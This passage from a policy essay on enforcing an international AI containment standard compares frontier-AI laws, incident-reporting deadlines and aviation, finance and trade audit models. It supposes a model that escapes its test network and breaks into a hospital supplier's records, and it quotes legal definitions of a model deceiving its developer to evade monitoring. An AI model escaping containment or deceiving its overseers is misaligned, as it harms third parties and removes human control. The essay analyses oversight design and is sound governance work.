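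The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production without first deducting the rest of the national stockpile, whose size it declined to disclose. Based on the record, the stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the whole 2005 allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had broken the parties' conditions and therefore US law.

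The court inferred from the experts' figures that two to four of the NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the EPA's rule. It still ruled against the group because it held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

Congress had told the EPA to grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the protocol. The NRDC argued that this wording covered later decisions the protocol authorised. The court replied that the protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on critical uses and did not set the conditions for them. If the later decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided that constitutional problem by treating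 the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

The court imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, it said, no one would think they had changed American law.

The ruling is narrow. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not formal "adjustments" to the phase-out schedule. Congress had expressly included adjustments in its definition of the protocol, and the court did not rule on whether adjustments bind the EPA. Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately to stress these limits. He also left open whether an international tribunal's judgments could bind the United States.

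The ruling also does not settle what the US owed other countries. A week later, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. Some legal scholars argue that these decisions bind the US internationally even if its courts cannot enforce them. That seems right at least for the 7,659 tonnes, because the treaty's ban would have applied to all new production without the parties' permission, but it is less clear for the conditions.

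Other constitutions are more open to international decisions. In the Netherlands, a binding decision of an international institution can take effect in domestic law once the government publishes it, provided its content can apply directly to people. The containment standard might therefore bind a Dutch developer without a new act of parliament, while an American developer could lawfully ignore it.

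If the US ever joined an AI treaty, Congress should do more than tell a regulator to act "consistently with" it. Congress could name the council's standards in the statute, as it named adjustments in the Clean Air Act, but a developer might still challenge that on constitutional grounds. It would be safer to require the regulator to turn each new standard into a domestic rule within, say, 90 days, or explain to Congress why it had not, because an American agency would be making the law under powers Congress gave it.

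### What the current laws require

No country has a containment standard to put into law yet, but several governments already regulate frontier developers. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the US, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois followed California and New York in July 2026. The Illinois entries below draw on Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) and, for penalties, on National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

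The federal entry covers Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The EU entry combines the AI Act with the voluntary code of practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. China's entry combines its 2023 rules on generative AI with its cybersecurity rules as they stood in January 2026. "Operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

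| Regime | Who is covered | Trigger | Testing duties | Incident deadline | Audits | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision based on capability | Evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No yearly audit; the code usually expects outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
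| California | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 10²⁶ operations; "large" means revenue above $500 million | No set tests; large developers follow their own frameworks | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
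| Illinois (mostly from 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | Yearly, by an independent firm | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal order | Developers that volunteer | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | Government access for up to 30 days before release to other partners | None | None | None |
| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | A public service; no computing or revenue threshold | Security assessment before launch if the service could sway public opinion | 4 hours for most network operators after a serious cyber incident | No yearly frontier-safety audit | 10 million yuan for the gravest cybersecurity violations |

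Unlike the containment standard, none of these regimes requires developers to run dangerous tests in isolation. The EU's code probably comes closest, since it treats a model copying its own weights out of a lab as a reportable incident.

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. That is a minor expense for a company of that size, though a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might hurt more.

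The federal process is hardest to compare, because the director of the National Security Agency sets its threshold in secret. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found that the process ran informally in its first eight weeks, without published criteria or defined timelines. She accepts that some technical details should stay classified but wants developers to be able to predict whether the government will review their models. She also suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. TechTarget (2026) also questions whether the review is really voluntary for companies bidding for government contracts.

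### How countries that share a text end up with different rules

Legislatures can change a rule when they copy it, as New York did. Its law adopted some of California's key definitions but cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That change was deliberate and easy to see, but other changes are harder to spot.

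One cause is vague wording about when the reporting period starts. In California, it starts when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. In New York, it can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose an engineer sees strange network traffic on a Monday and managers confirm on Friday that a model has escaped. New York's deadline could expire on Thursday, before the managers confirm the escape. A developer in California could argue that its 15 days began on Friday.

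Experts can read the same statute differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois's whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says whistleblower protections begin a year later. They may be describing different parts of the same rules, but an employee with concerns would want to know which date applies.

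An international standard would also have to be translated, and officials might read it differently in each language. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. If the Chinese text of the containment standard required reports of "*anquan* incidents", officials might apply it mainly to hackers breaking into a lab, while officials reading "safety incidents" in the English text thought of models escaping containment. The Vienna Convention presumes that a treaty's terms mean the same in each of its official languages, but this only helps if someone notices the mismatch. The drafters could avoid the problem by describing the event, for example "a model under test sends data to a computer outside the test environment".

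Thresholds also determine which developers must obey the law. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations meets the EU's threshold but not California's. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

De Mooy points out that developers can keep a training run just under a computing threshold, and that better algorithms let them do more with the same computing power. She also notes that training after the main run can add dangerous skills with little computing power. California and New York partly deal with this by counting later training towards the total, but training that uses little computing power barely changes that total. De Mooy recommends using computing power as a first screen, combined with tests for dangerous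 capabilities. This approach also seems right for the containment standard.

California's revenue threshold creates a stranger gap. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train an extremely capable model, earn $400 million a year, and face no fine under this clause for hiding an incident. New York copied this gap too.

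Exemptions and limits on scope leave out other cases. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research on AI, and its law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, so it would normally not cover an unreleased model being tested in Texas. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and China's generative AI rules exclude services not offered to the public. These exclusions make sense for ordinary research, but they leave out the stage that a containment standard is meant to cover.

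A good law can fail if regulators are weak. For example, a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches achieves little in a country that has no office to receive the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed some confidential schemes.

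Governments may also weaken a rule on purpose. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, required extensive testing, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports within 72 hours. The 2025 law dropped the testing and shutdown requirements and allowed 15 days for most reports. This was an open democratic choice, and supporters might fairly prefer a modest law to none. A treaty member would have less freedom to weaken the containment standard.

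### One breach in New York, California and the EU

Suppose a large developer works on its models in San Francisco and New York. It has signed the EU's code and sells a model in Europe. In March 2027 it tests an update of that model for hacking skills. A badly configured server lets the model reach the internet, where it breaks into the records of a company that supplies hospitals. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, engineers work out what happened. Nobody is hurt, and the model's weights never leave the lab.

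Under the containment standard, the developer would have to report this by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Under current law, it might not have to tell either US state anything. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, comes true and causes harm
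- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception

The escape probably fits none of them. The last might apply if the model had hidden its actions from the engineers, but lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was "designed" to provoke deception. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was injured.

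| Rule | Nobody is hurt | A patient is injured | The escape still threatens lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment standard | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York | Probably no duty | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| California | Probably no duty | Tuesday 16 March | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU code | Saturday 6 March | Saturday 6 March | Wednesday 3 March if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

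The table also shows that the containment standard has no shorter deadline for emergencies. The council should copy the states' 24-hour rule.

The EU's dates depend on the model being an update of one already on sale. For a completely new model, the developer could argue that the exclusion for testing before release applied. The code is voluntary, and a developer that had not signed it would be bound only by the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That developer might deny that an escape with no injuries was serious.

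Even a prompt report might not reach other countries at risk. California's law lets officials pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, and New York's lets them share reports with other government bodies. Neither requires them to warn a foreign government whose hospitals are at risk. Both exempt the reports from public-records requests, which is sensible while a flaw remains unfixed. State A's law should require its regulator to forward every breach report to the international body the same day.

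### Which differences matter

Lawyers disagree about how similar the three US state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, since the laws share most definitions but differ on deadlines, audits and the agencies that receive reports.

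A difference between jurisdictions' laws matters for safety only if a developer could use it to run a test that the standard forbids or to hide a breach reportable elsewhere. Separate reporting forms for California and New York are harmless, and so are different formats for safety frameworks if the contents are the same.

The injury requirement fails this test badly, because it lets developers leave escapes unreported if nobody was hurt. Other labs most need reports of these near misses, which reveal a flaw before it kills someone. California's lawmakers could have drawn the line elsewhere, since the same statute's section on whistleblowers defines a critical incident slightly more widely, to include unauthorised access to a model's weights that damages property. The exclusion of testing before release is just as serious, and the lack of a penalty for smaller developers is easy to exploit.

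A gap in one country's law matters less if a developer has to obey a stricter law elsewhere. The three US state laws reach well beyond the states' borders, and Mondaq notes that any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states may have to comply. OpenAI has published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. But, like other rules for sellers, these laws do little about a model that escapes before its release.

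### Can different rules help governments learn?

There is a decent case for letting countries differ, because nobody knows the best reporting deadline or how to audit a frontier lab, and a single world rule could spread one mistake everywhere. Illinois modeled its law on California's and added audits. Other states can see whether those audits find serious problems after 2028 or produce only paperwork before taking on the expense themselves. New York and California could also compare reports made under a 72-hour deadline with reports made under a 15-day deadline.

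Governments may learn less in practice than this suggests. Only a few companies are involved, and if they follow the strictest rule everywhere, governments will have no differences to study. The annual summaries that California and New York plan to publish will contain only anonymised, combined figures, which may make it hard to tell why one rule worked better. A shared list of incident types would help a lot, because governments could then try different rules and still compare the results.

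The usual American argument for such experiments comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try them "without risk to the rest of the country". Audit methods and reporting forms meet that condition, so State A should be free to try its own, but a failure in a connected test could reach every other member.

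## Auditing how states carry the standard out

Suppose State A passes its statute, puts a regulator in charge of AI labs, and tells the international body that it complies with the standard. The other 59 members would want some proof. The body could inspect every lab itself, but its inspectors would have only the powers that each host government gave them. International bodies in aviation, shipping and finance mostly audit governments instead. In the containment example, auditors would ask whether State A's regulator would notice a dangerous test on a connected machine, and how it would respond.

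Auditing governments is cheaper, and it keeps responsibility with the authority that can stop a test. But auditors may approve good laws that nobody enforces.

### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme on 1 January 1999, after members complained that some governments could not supervise their own aviation industries. The ICAO Assembly made the audits compulsory for all members, according to the reference article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. ICAO reports that auditors had covered 187 of its 193 members by January 2025. They audit only the authorities that oversee airlines and airports, not the airlines and airports themselves.

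The auditors used a list of 790 standard questions between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one of eight subjects, such as accident investigation, and to one of eight "critical elements" of a working system. Five elements cover what a state has to set up: a law, detailed regulations, a regulator, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover how the state uses these to license firms, keep checking them and fix the problems it finds.

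The state submits documents through a website, and an audit team then visits. The state has to prove that it complies, because the auditors record a finding whenever they cannot get enough evidence. A finding can even concern non-binding ICAO guidance. To close a finding, the state must fix every deficiency in it and ICAO must verify the evidence. ICAO can check a new law from its offices in Montreal, but it normally has to visit the state to check whether inspections happen.

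The score, called effective implementation, is simple:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions applied to State A and it satisfied 490, it would score 70%. Each question counts equally, so a gap in the training records lowers the score as much as a failure to act against a dangerous airline. ICAO partly corrects for this by giving separate scores for the three practical elements and for a set of priority questions that bear directly on safety.

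In addition to percentage scores, ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting a firm that does not meet minimum requirements keep operating. It gives every member the full technical details so that other governments can protect themselves. ICAO declared one new concern in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025).

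Between visits, ICAO can send a state a mandatory information request. Each state signs a memorandum that obliges it to answer, and ICAO can treat a missing or incomplete answer as grounds for a finding. It sent two of these requests in 2025. An AI body should have the same power, because a government that is hiding something will often reply late.

ICAO has become more open about its audits over time. By mid-2008 all its members had agreed to publish some audit results, but each could choose between a one-page chart and the full report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Today anyone can compare a country's scores with the world average in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

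### Governments write rules faster than they enforce them

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average had reached 69% in 2025. The average state therefore satisfied about 69% of the questions that applied to it, but this figure does not directly measure how many flights were safe. For the 159 states with at least one activity under the current system, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% at the end of 2024.

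Most of that progress came from setting things up. Over the ten years, the five elements that cover laws, institutions and staff rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while the three practical elements rose by only 3.7. The score for fixing known safety problems went from 55.1% to 57.1%, which is almost nothing for a decade's work. The figures for each region at the end of 2024, from the same ICAO report, show how far practice can trail the law:

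| Region | Aviation law | Continuing checks on firms | Fixing safety problems | Gap between law and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and Central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% | 47 points |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 46.4% | 37.6% | 36 points |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 68.0% | 60.9% | 23 points |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 74.5% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 18 points |
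| South America | 78.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% | 14 points |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% | 14 points |
| Asia-Pacific | 69.0% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 12 points |
| World | 78.3% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 21 points |

West and Central Africa scores nearly as well as Europe on legislation but about half as well on fixing problems. A parliament can pass a model law once, with outside help, but a regulator has to pay inspectors every year and be willing to ground an airline that the government may own.

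Averages also hide big differences between neighbours. Africa scored 62.2% in 2025, and three of its states had significant safety concerns, according to *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation from the African airlines' association (AFRAA). But the same presentation gives Côte d'Ivoire 93.78%, far above the world average.

### Whether the audits change anything

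Nigeria is an encouraging case. Its score rose from 70.12% in a 2023 audit to 91.45% after ICAO sent a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). These missions check only whether a state has fixed the problems auditors found earlier, so the score is much more likely to rise than to fall. The increase still suggests that the audit led Nigerian officials to do a lot of work.

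The wider record is more mixed. Among states audited more than once over ten years, ICAO counted 50 cases where the score rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 where it fell, by an average of 15. ICAO sees this as evidence that its programme works, which seems generous given that scores fell in 44% of the repeat audits. ICAO also considers earlier results when it decides which states to audit, and states that did unusually badly once would tend to improve somewhat anyway.

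ICAO also points out that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than it would expect at the earlier accident rate and today's traffic. It acknowledges that better technology and other measures helped. Without a group of similar, unaudited countries for comparison, nobody can say how much the audits contributed.

The programme is also slow. ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025, and at that pace it would take almost 13 years to visit every member once. Governments postponed seven activities that year, compared with ten in the previous three years combined. ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, records 2,862 new findings in 2025 and only 985 closed. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, says there in an interview that ICAO needs to consider time limits on old results. An AI body would need them from the start, since labs would have changed too much for even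 a two-year-old audit to describe them accurately.

### What shipping and finance do differently

In 2006 the IMO began auditing states that volunteered, and in January 2016 it made audits compulsory by amending SOLAS and other treaties through tacit acceptance. Auditors check how a state supervises ships under its flag, foreign ships in its ports and the waters off its coast. They report findings but give no overall score, and the IMO leaves out countries' names when it publishes general lessons from the audits.

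This discretion may make governments more candid, but it makes progress very hard for outsiders to measure. Many flag states also pay private firms, called classification societies, to inspect their ships, and auditors have repeatedly found that governments supervise these firms poorly. Foreign port inspectors provide an independent check on shipping that has no equivalent for AI labs. They board ships and detain the dangerous ones, and their records show which flag states perform badly in practice, whatever their laws require.

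The Financial Action Task Force has the best answer to laws that exist only on paper. It rates each country's laws and their results separately. Assessors first rate how well the laws meet each of 40 recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They then rate 11 outcomes, such as whether the country convicts money launderers and confiscates their assets, from "high" to "low". A country with an excellent statute but no convictions can therefore be rated "compliant" for its law and "low" for the outcome.

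The two ratings often differ. In a 2022 review, the task force put satisfactory compliance with its recommendations at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. But only about half of countries had adequate laws to prevent criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, and fewer than one in ten were effective at preventing it. The evaluations, backed by the threat of blacklisting, clearly persuaded governments to pass laws. There is much less evidence that they reduced money laundering, partly because nobody knows how much there is.

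Effectiveness ratings are open to dispute because they depend on judgement. Assessors can compare two legal texts fairly mechanically, but reasonable people can disagree about whether 20 convictions a year is good for a country of ten million. Governments lobby over these ratings, and other members approve the final report. An AI body should accept this problem, because the alternative is to assess only what is easy to measure.

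The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules on how much capital banks must hold, mostly assesses the text of its members' rules. It has no treaty and its rules are not legally binding, but teams of experts from member countries compare each member's bank rules with the agreed ones and publish a grade. In December 2014 the committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the third of its four grades. Among other things, the EU had exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks on derivatives they traded with some companies, pension funds and governments. The United States got the second-best grade that month.

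The EU disagreed with parts of the assessment and has kept the derivatives exemption through later changes to its rules. Some other members, including China and Switzerland, amended their rules before their assessments were finished. Publicity can evidently get officials to correct gaps they have little interest in keeping, but a powerful member that chose its exception deliberately may accept a bad grade. The same would probably happen if an AI body criticised a major host state for protecting its developers.

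Banks under the same rules can apply them differently. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to calculate the risk of the same hypothetical portfolios. Their answers differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points, although most banks were closer together. Auditors who read only the rules would have missed this. An AI body could run a similar exercise by sending every regulator the same description of a test network and asking whether it counts as isolated.

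### When the regulator relies on the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying the design. US law lets it delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, and about 1,500 people at Boeing did such work under an FAA office with around 45 staff. Regulators elsewhere relied heavily on the FAA's approval, as their agreements with the US allowed. So an airline passenger in Jakarta depended on Indonesia's regulator, which depended on the FAA, which depended on Boeing's engineers.

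In 2019 a panel with experts from the FAA and nine other aviation authorities found that the FAA had not adequately understood MCAS, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airlines needed to give. No procedure would fully prevent such dishonesty, but a regulator with more engineers of its own would have been more likely to ask the right questions.

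ICAO's audit questions cover delegation. States must supervise the people they appoint to do safety work for them, and auditors can check that this supervision exists. But auditors do not re-examine aircraft designs, so a country could do well in the audit and still approve a dangerous plane.

After the second crash, other governments stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. The EU's safety agency reviewed the redesigned plane itself and cleared it about two months after the FAA did. A state may rely on another's approval most of the time, but it needs the right and the expertise to conduct its own review.

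Delegation is sometimes reasonable. Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than any official could, and a regulator that checked every part itself would need an enormous staff. Commercial aviation still delegates much of this work, and ICAO counted only four fatal accidents across 38 million airline flights in 2025. AI regulators will have to rely on developers' engineers too. For containment, though, someone besides the developer should also check that a test environment is closed, because the check is a small job and a mistake could have huge consequences.

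### An audit for the containment standard

State A's agreement with the body should oblige it to answer questions by a deadline, let auditors interview its officials, and take them into labs. State A would also need a domestic law that lets its regulator bring foreign auditors along. The auditors would examine each part of the system twice:

| Subject | What State A should have on paper | What the auditors check in practice |
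|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A law that lets the regulator enter labs, see logs, stop tests and impose fines | How the regulator used these powers in its most recent cases |
| Inspectors | Enough posts, training rules and limits on working for developers | Whether an inspector can find a deliberate flaw in a practice network |
| Test records | A duty on developers to log every dangerous-capability test | Whether a sample of entries matches computing and network logs |
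| Incident reports | A 72-hour deadline and an office to receive reports | Whether developers' internal security records contain breaches that nobody reported |

If State A satisfied 38 of 40 questions on paper and 18 of 40 in practice, a single score would be 70%, close to aviation's world average. Separate scores of 95% and 45% would show that State A has the law but often fails to enforce it. The body should publish both scores and never average them.

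A site visit might take three days, with State A's regulator leading and the auditors watching. On the first day, the auditors choose which tests to examine, using the computing logs rather than a list from the developer. On the second, the inspector tries to send a harmless file from the test environment to a computer outside it. The auditors then compare the network's current settings with its settings on the dates of the chosen tests, because a developer could close a connection the night before the visit. On the third day, they stage a mock breach and time how long the report takes to reach the regulator and then the international body.

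The auditors' chance of finding dangerous tests run on connected machines depends heavily on how many tests they sample. Suppose the developer ran 200 dangerous tests in a year, ten of them on connected machines. A random sample of 20 tests would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance. But if only one test was run on a connected machine, a sample of 40 would have just a 20% chance of including it, and that test might be the one that mattered. The auditors should therefore examine every test of the most capable models and sample the rest.

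A state that reports no incidents may have careful developers or developers who don't report their incidents, so a clean record should not reassure auditors much. Interviewing staff without managers present and comparing the state's reports with what outside security researchers have noticed would help auditors tell which is the case.

The body also needs an urgent warning like ICAO's "significant safety concern." If auditors found that State A was knowingly letting a lab run dangerous tests on a connected network, the body should tell all 60 members within a day, rather than leave the finding to be reflected in a percentage in an annual report.

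The body should audit members more often where the risk is higher. If six members host frontier developers, it could audit those six every year and the other 54 every four years, for a total of about 20 audits a year. That is close to the 21 audits and validation missions that ICAO carried out in 2025.

### Trade secrets and classified work

Developers will worry that foreign auditors might steal their methods. This worry is easier to address than it looks for this standard, because auditors who check isolation need to see network diagrams, test logs and security records, but not the model's weights or training data. They can read sensitive files on the developer's own machines and leave without copies. An audit of how dangerous a model is would require much deeper access, which is a reason to keep the two audits separate.

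Some records would still help a competitor, for instance by revealing what a company is about to release. The treaty could bar auditors from working for a rival developer for two years after an audit, and State A could reject a particular auditor without giving a reason. It should not be able to reject every auditor, so after two refusals the body would choose one.

Audits are harder when they involve security secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country protect sensitive information during an inspection by covering equipment or logging off computers. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but in an AI lab they would need to examine the computers. ICAO's practice may be more useful. It publishes its safety scores but not the detailed results of its separate security audits, and an AI body could treat its findings on labs' defences the same way.

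A government might also classify its riskiest testing and keep auditors out altogether. The body could ask State A how many sites it had excluded and whether any commercial models were tested there, and print the answers beside the scores. Auditors still could not inspect those sites, but other governments would at least know that the high score covered four sites out of seven.

### What the AI safety institutes can supply

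Several governments already have small teams that test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reported that by August 2024 the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada had AI safety institutes, and that the EU's AI Office did similar work. It argued that the institutes were well placed to help write standards because they had technical experts inside government and already worked with one another. Priorities have since shifted. In 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US reorganised its own as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

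The stronger institutes could lend an AI body frontier-model testers, methods and software. They could also train inspectors from countries that have no institute. They cannot supply much legal authority, because they mostly work with developers by agreement. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, since the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access to models, though not for research or testing done before release.

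Auditing a regulator also takes different skills from testing a model. An expert who can get a chatbot to write malware may not know how to tell whether a foreign ministry's inspection records are genuine. In 2026, before introducing new questions on safety management, ICAO trained all of its more than 110 auditors to distinguish procedures that officials actually use from those that merely exist. ICAO had been conducting audits for 27 years by then, and that its auditors still needed this training suggests the skill is hard to learn.

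Too few countries have inspection expertise to lend to others. The World Internet Conference found that most of the countries it assessed had relatively strong institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. A small country could ask a regional body to inspect its AI labs. Some countries rely on regional bodies for aviation inspections, though under ICAO's rules the state remains responsible for the result.

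The audits would need a feasible number of staff. Twenty audits a year, with five auditors spending two weeks on each, would take 200 person-weeks. Even if preparation and writing took another 400, about 15 full-time auditors could do the work. The body would have to pay them well, because developers would want to hire the same people. It should also give them a secure budget. An *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* once found that ICAO's regular budget provided nothing to maintain the programme's critical computer systems.

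An institute should never audit its own government, and few governments would welcome a team made up entirely of a rival's officials. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rated a small group of like-minded countries high on expertise but low on legitimacy, and a global group high on legitimacy but low on expertise. Mixed teams are the obvious compromise. If State A were an American ally, its team might include a British tester, a Brazilian auditor with aviation experience and a network engineer from Singapore, with a Chinese expert reviewing the evidence afterwards. State A would probably object to the Chinese review, but without it China would have little reason to believe the result.

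## Using trade law and other treaties to extend a standard

State B never joined the AI body, so auditors cannot visit it and the containment standard does not bind it. But State B has probably joined dozens of other treaties. If one of them required its members to follow international safety standards, the containment standard could apply to State B indirectly. Lawyers call such a clause a rule of reference, and it can give a voluntary standard legal weight for governments that never voted on it.

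Food is the best-known example. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly, adopts food standards that no government has to follow. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits on drug residues in meat "are not binding" (Hansard, 1995). But the WTO had opened that January, and two of its agreements require members to base certain national rules on international standards. The WTO's members include the US, China and most other countries.

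### What the trade agreement asks for

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about a product's characteristics or the related ways of making it. Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for these regulations, unless a standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve their legitimate objectives.

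Article 2.5 gives members a reason to follow the standard closely. If a regulation pursues one of the aims listed in the agreement and is in accordance with an international standard, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The listed aims include national security and human health or safety, so a rule on AI containment would probably qualify. A complaining country can still try to rebut the presumption, and the presumption does not protect a rule that treats foreign products worse than domestic ones.

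### Peru's sardines

In 1978 Codex adopted a standard for canned sardines and similar fish, covering 21 species. It reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around Europe. Sellers of the other 20 species could use the word with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". A stricter 1989 regulation of the European Communities, as the EU's trade arm was then known, barred sellers from using "sardines" for any species except *Sardina pilchardus*, even with a qualifier.

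Peru, which exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, brought a WTO complaint against the European Communities. The Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled for Peru in *European Communities* (2002).

Europe had argued that a standard counts only if the international body adopted it by consensus. The judges compared the TBT Agreement with the technical guide from which it takes most of its terms. The guide defines a standard as a document "established by consensus", and the judges concluded that the trade negotiators had left those words out deliberately. Standards bodies can still require consensus in their own procedures. This part of the ruling did not decide the case, because there was no evidence in the record that Codex had adopted the sardine standard without consensus.

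The judges then asked whether Europe had based its regulation on the standard. Europe argued that a "rational relationship" between the two was enough, and pointed out that it had copied the standard's paragraph on *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges replied that a standard cannot be the basis for a rule that contradicts it, and that a member may not use only the parts it likes. Europe also claimed that its regulation had nothing to do with other species. The judges disagreed, comparing this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

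Peru also had to prove that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve Europe's aims, which included protecting consumers. It succeeded, partly because the evidence did not show that most Europeans took "sardines" to mean only one species. In 2003 Europe changed its rule to let sellers of other species use "sardines" with the scientific name.

### Standards that passed by a few votes

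The sardine ruling matters most for bodies that decide by close votes, as Codex sometimes does. In July 1995 it considered residue limits for five growth hormones used in cattle. European governments, which banned such hormones, wanted to wait for a scientific conference. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the meeting, their motion to adjourn failed by 28 votes to 31, with five abstentions. The US then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer regretted that delegates had made such a far-reaching decision in secret.

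The US and Canada challenged Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which names Codex as a source of international standards. The environmental law group Earthjustice complained in *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* that the first WTO panel had told Europe to adopt the Codex limits or prove a health risk. The Appellate Body softened that ruling in 1998, holding that a rule can be based on a standard without conforming to it and that the complaining country has to make its case first. Europe still lost because it had no adequate risk assessment to support the ban. It kept the ban anyway, the US and Canada imposed tariffs on European goods, and Europe later settled with both by agreeing to import more hormone-free beef.

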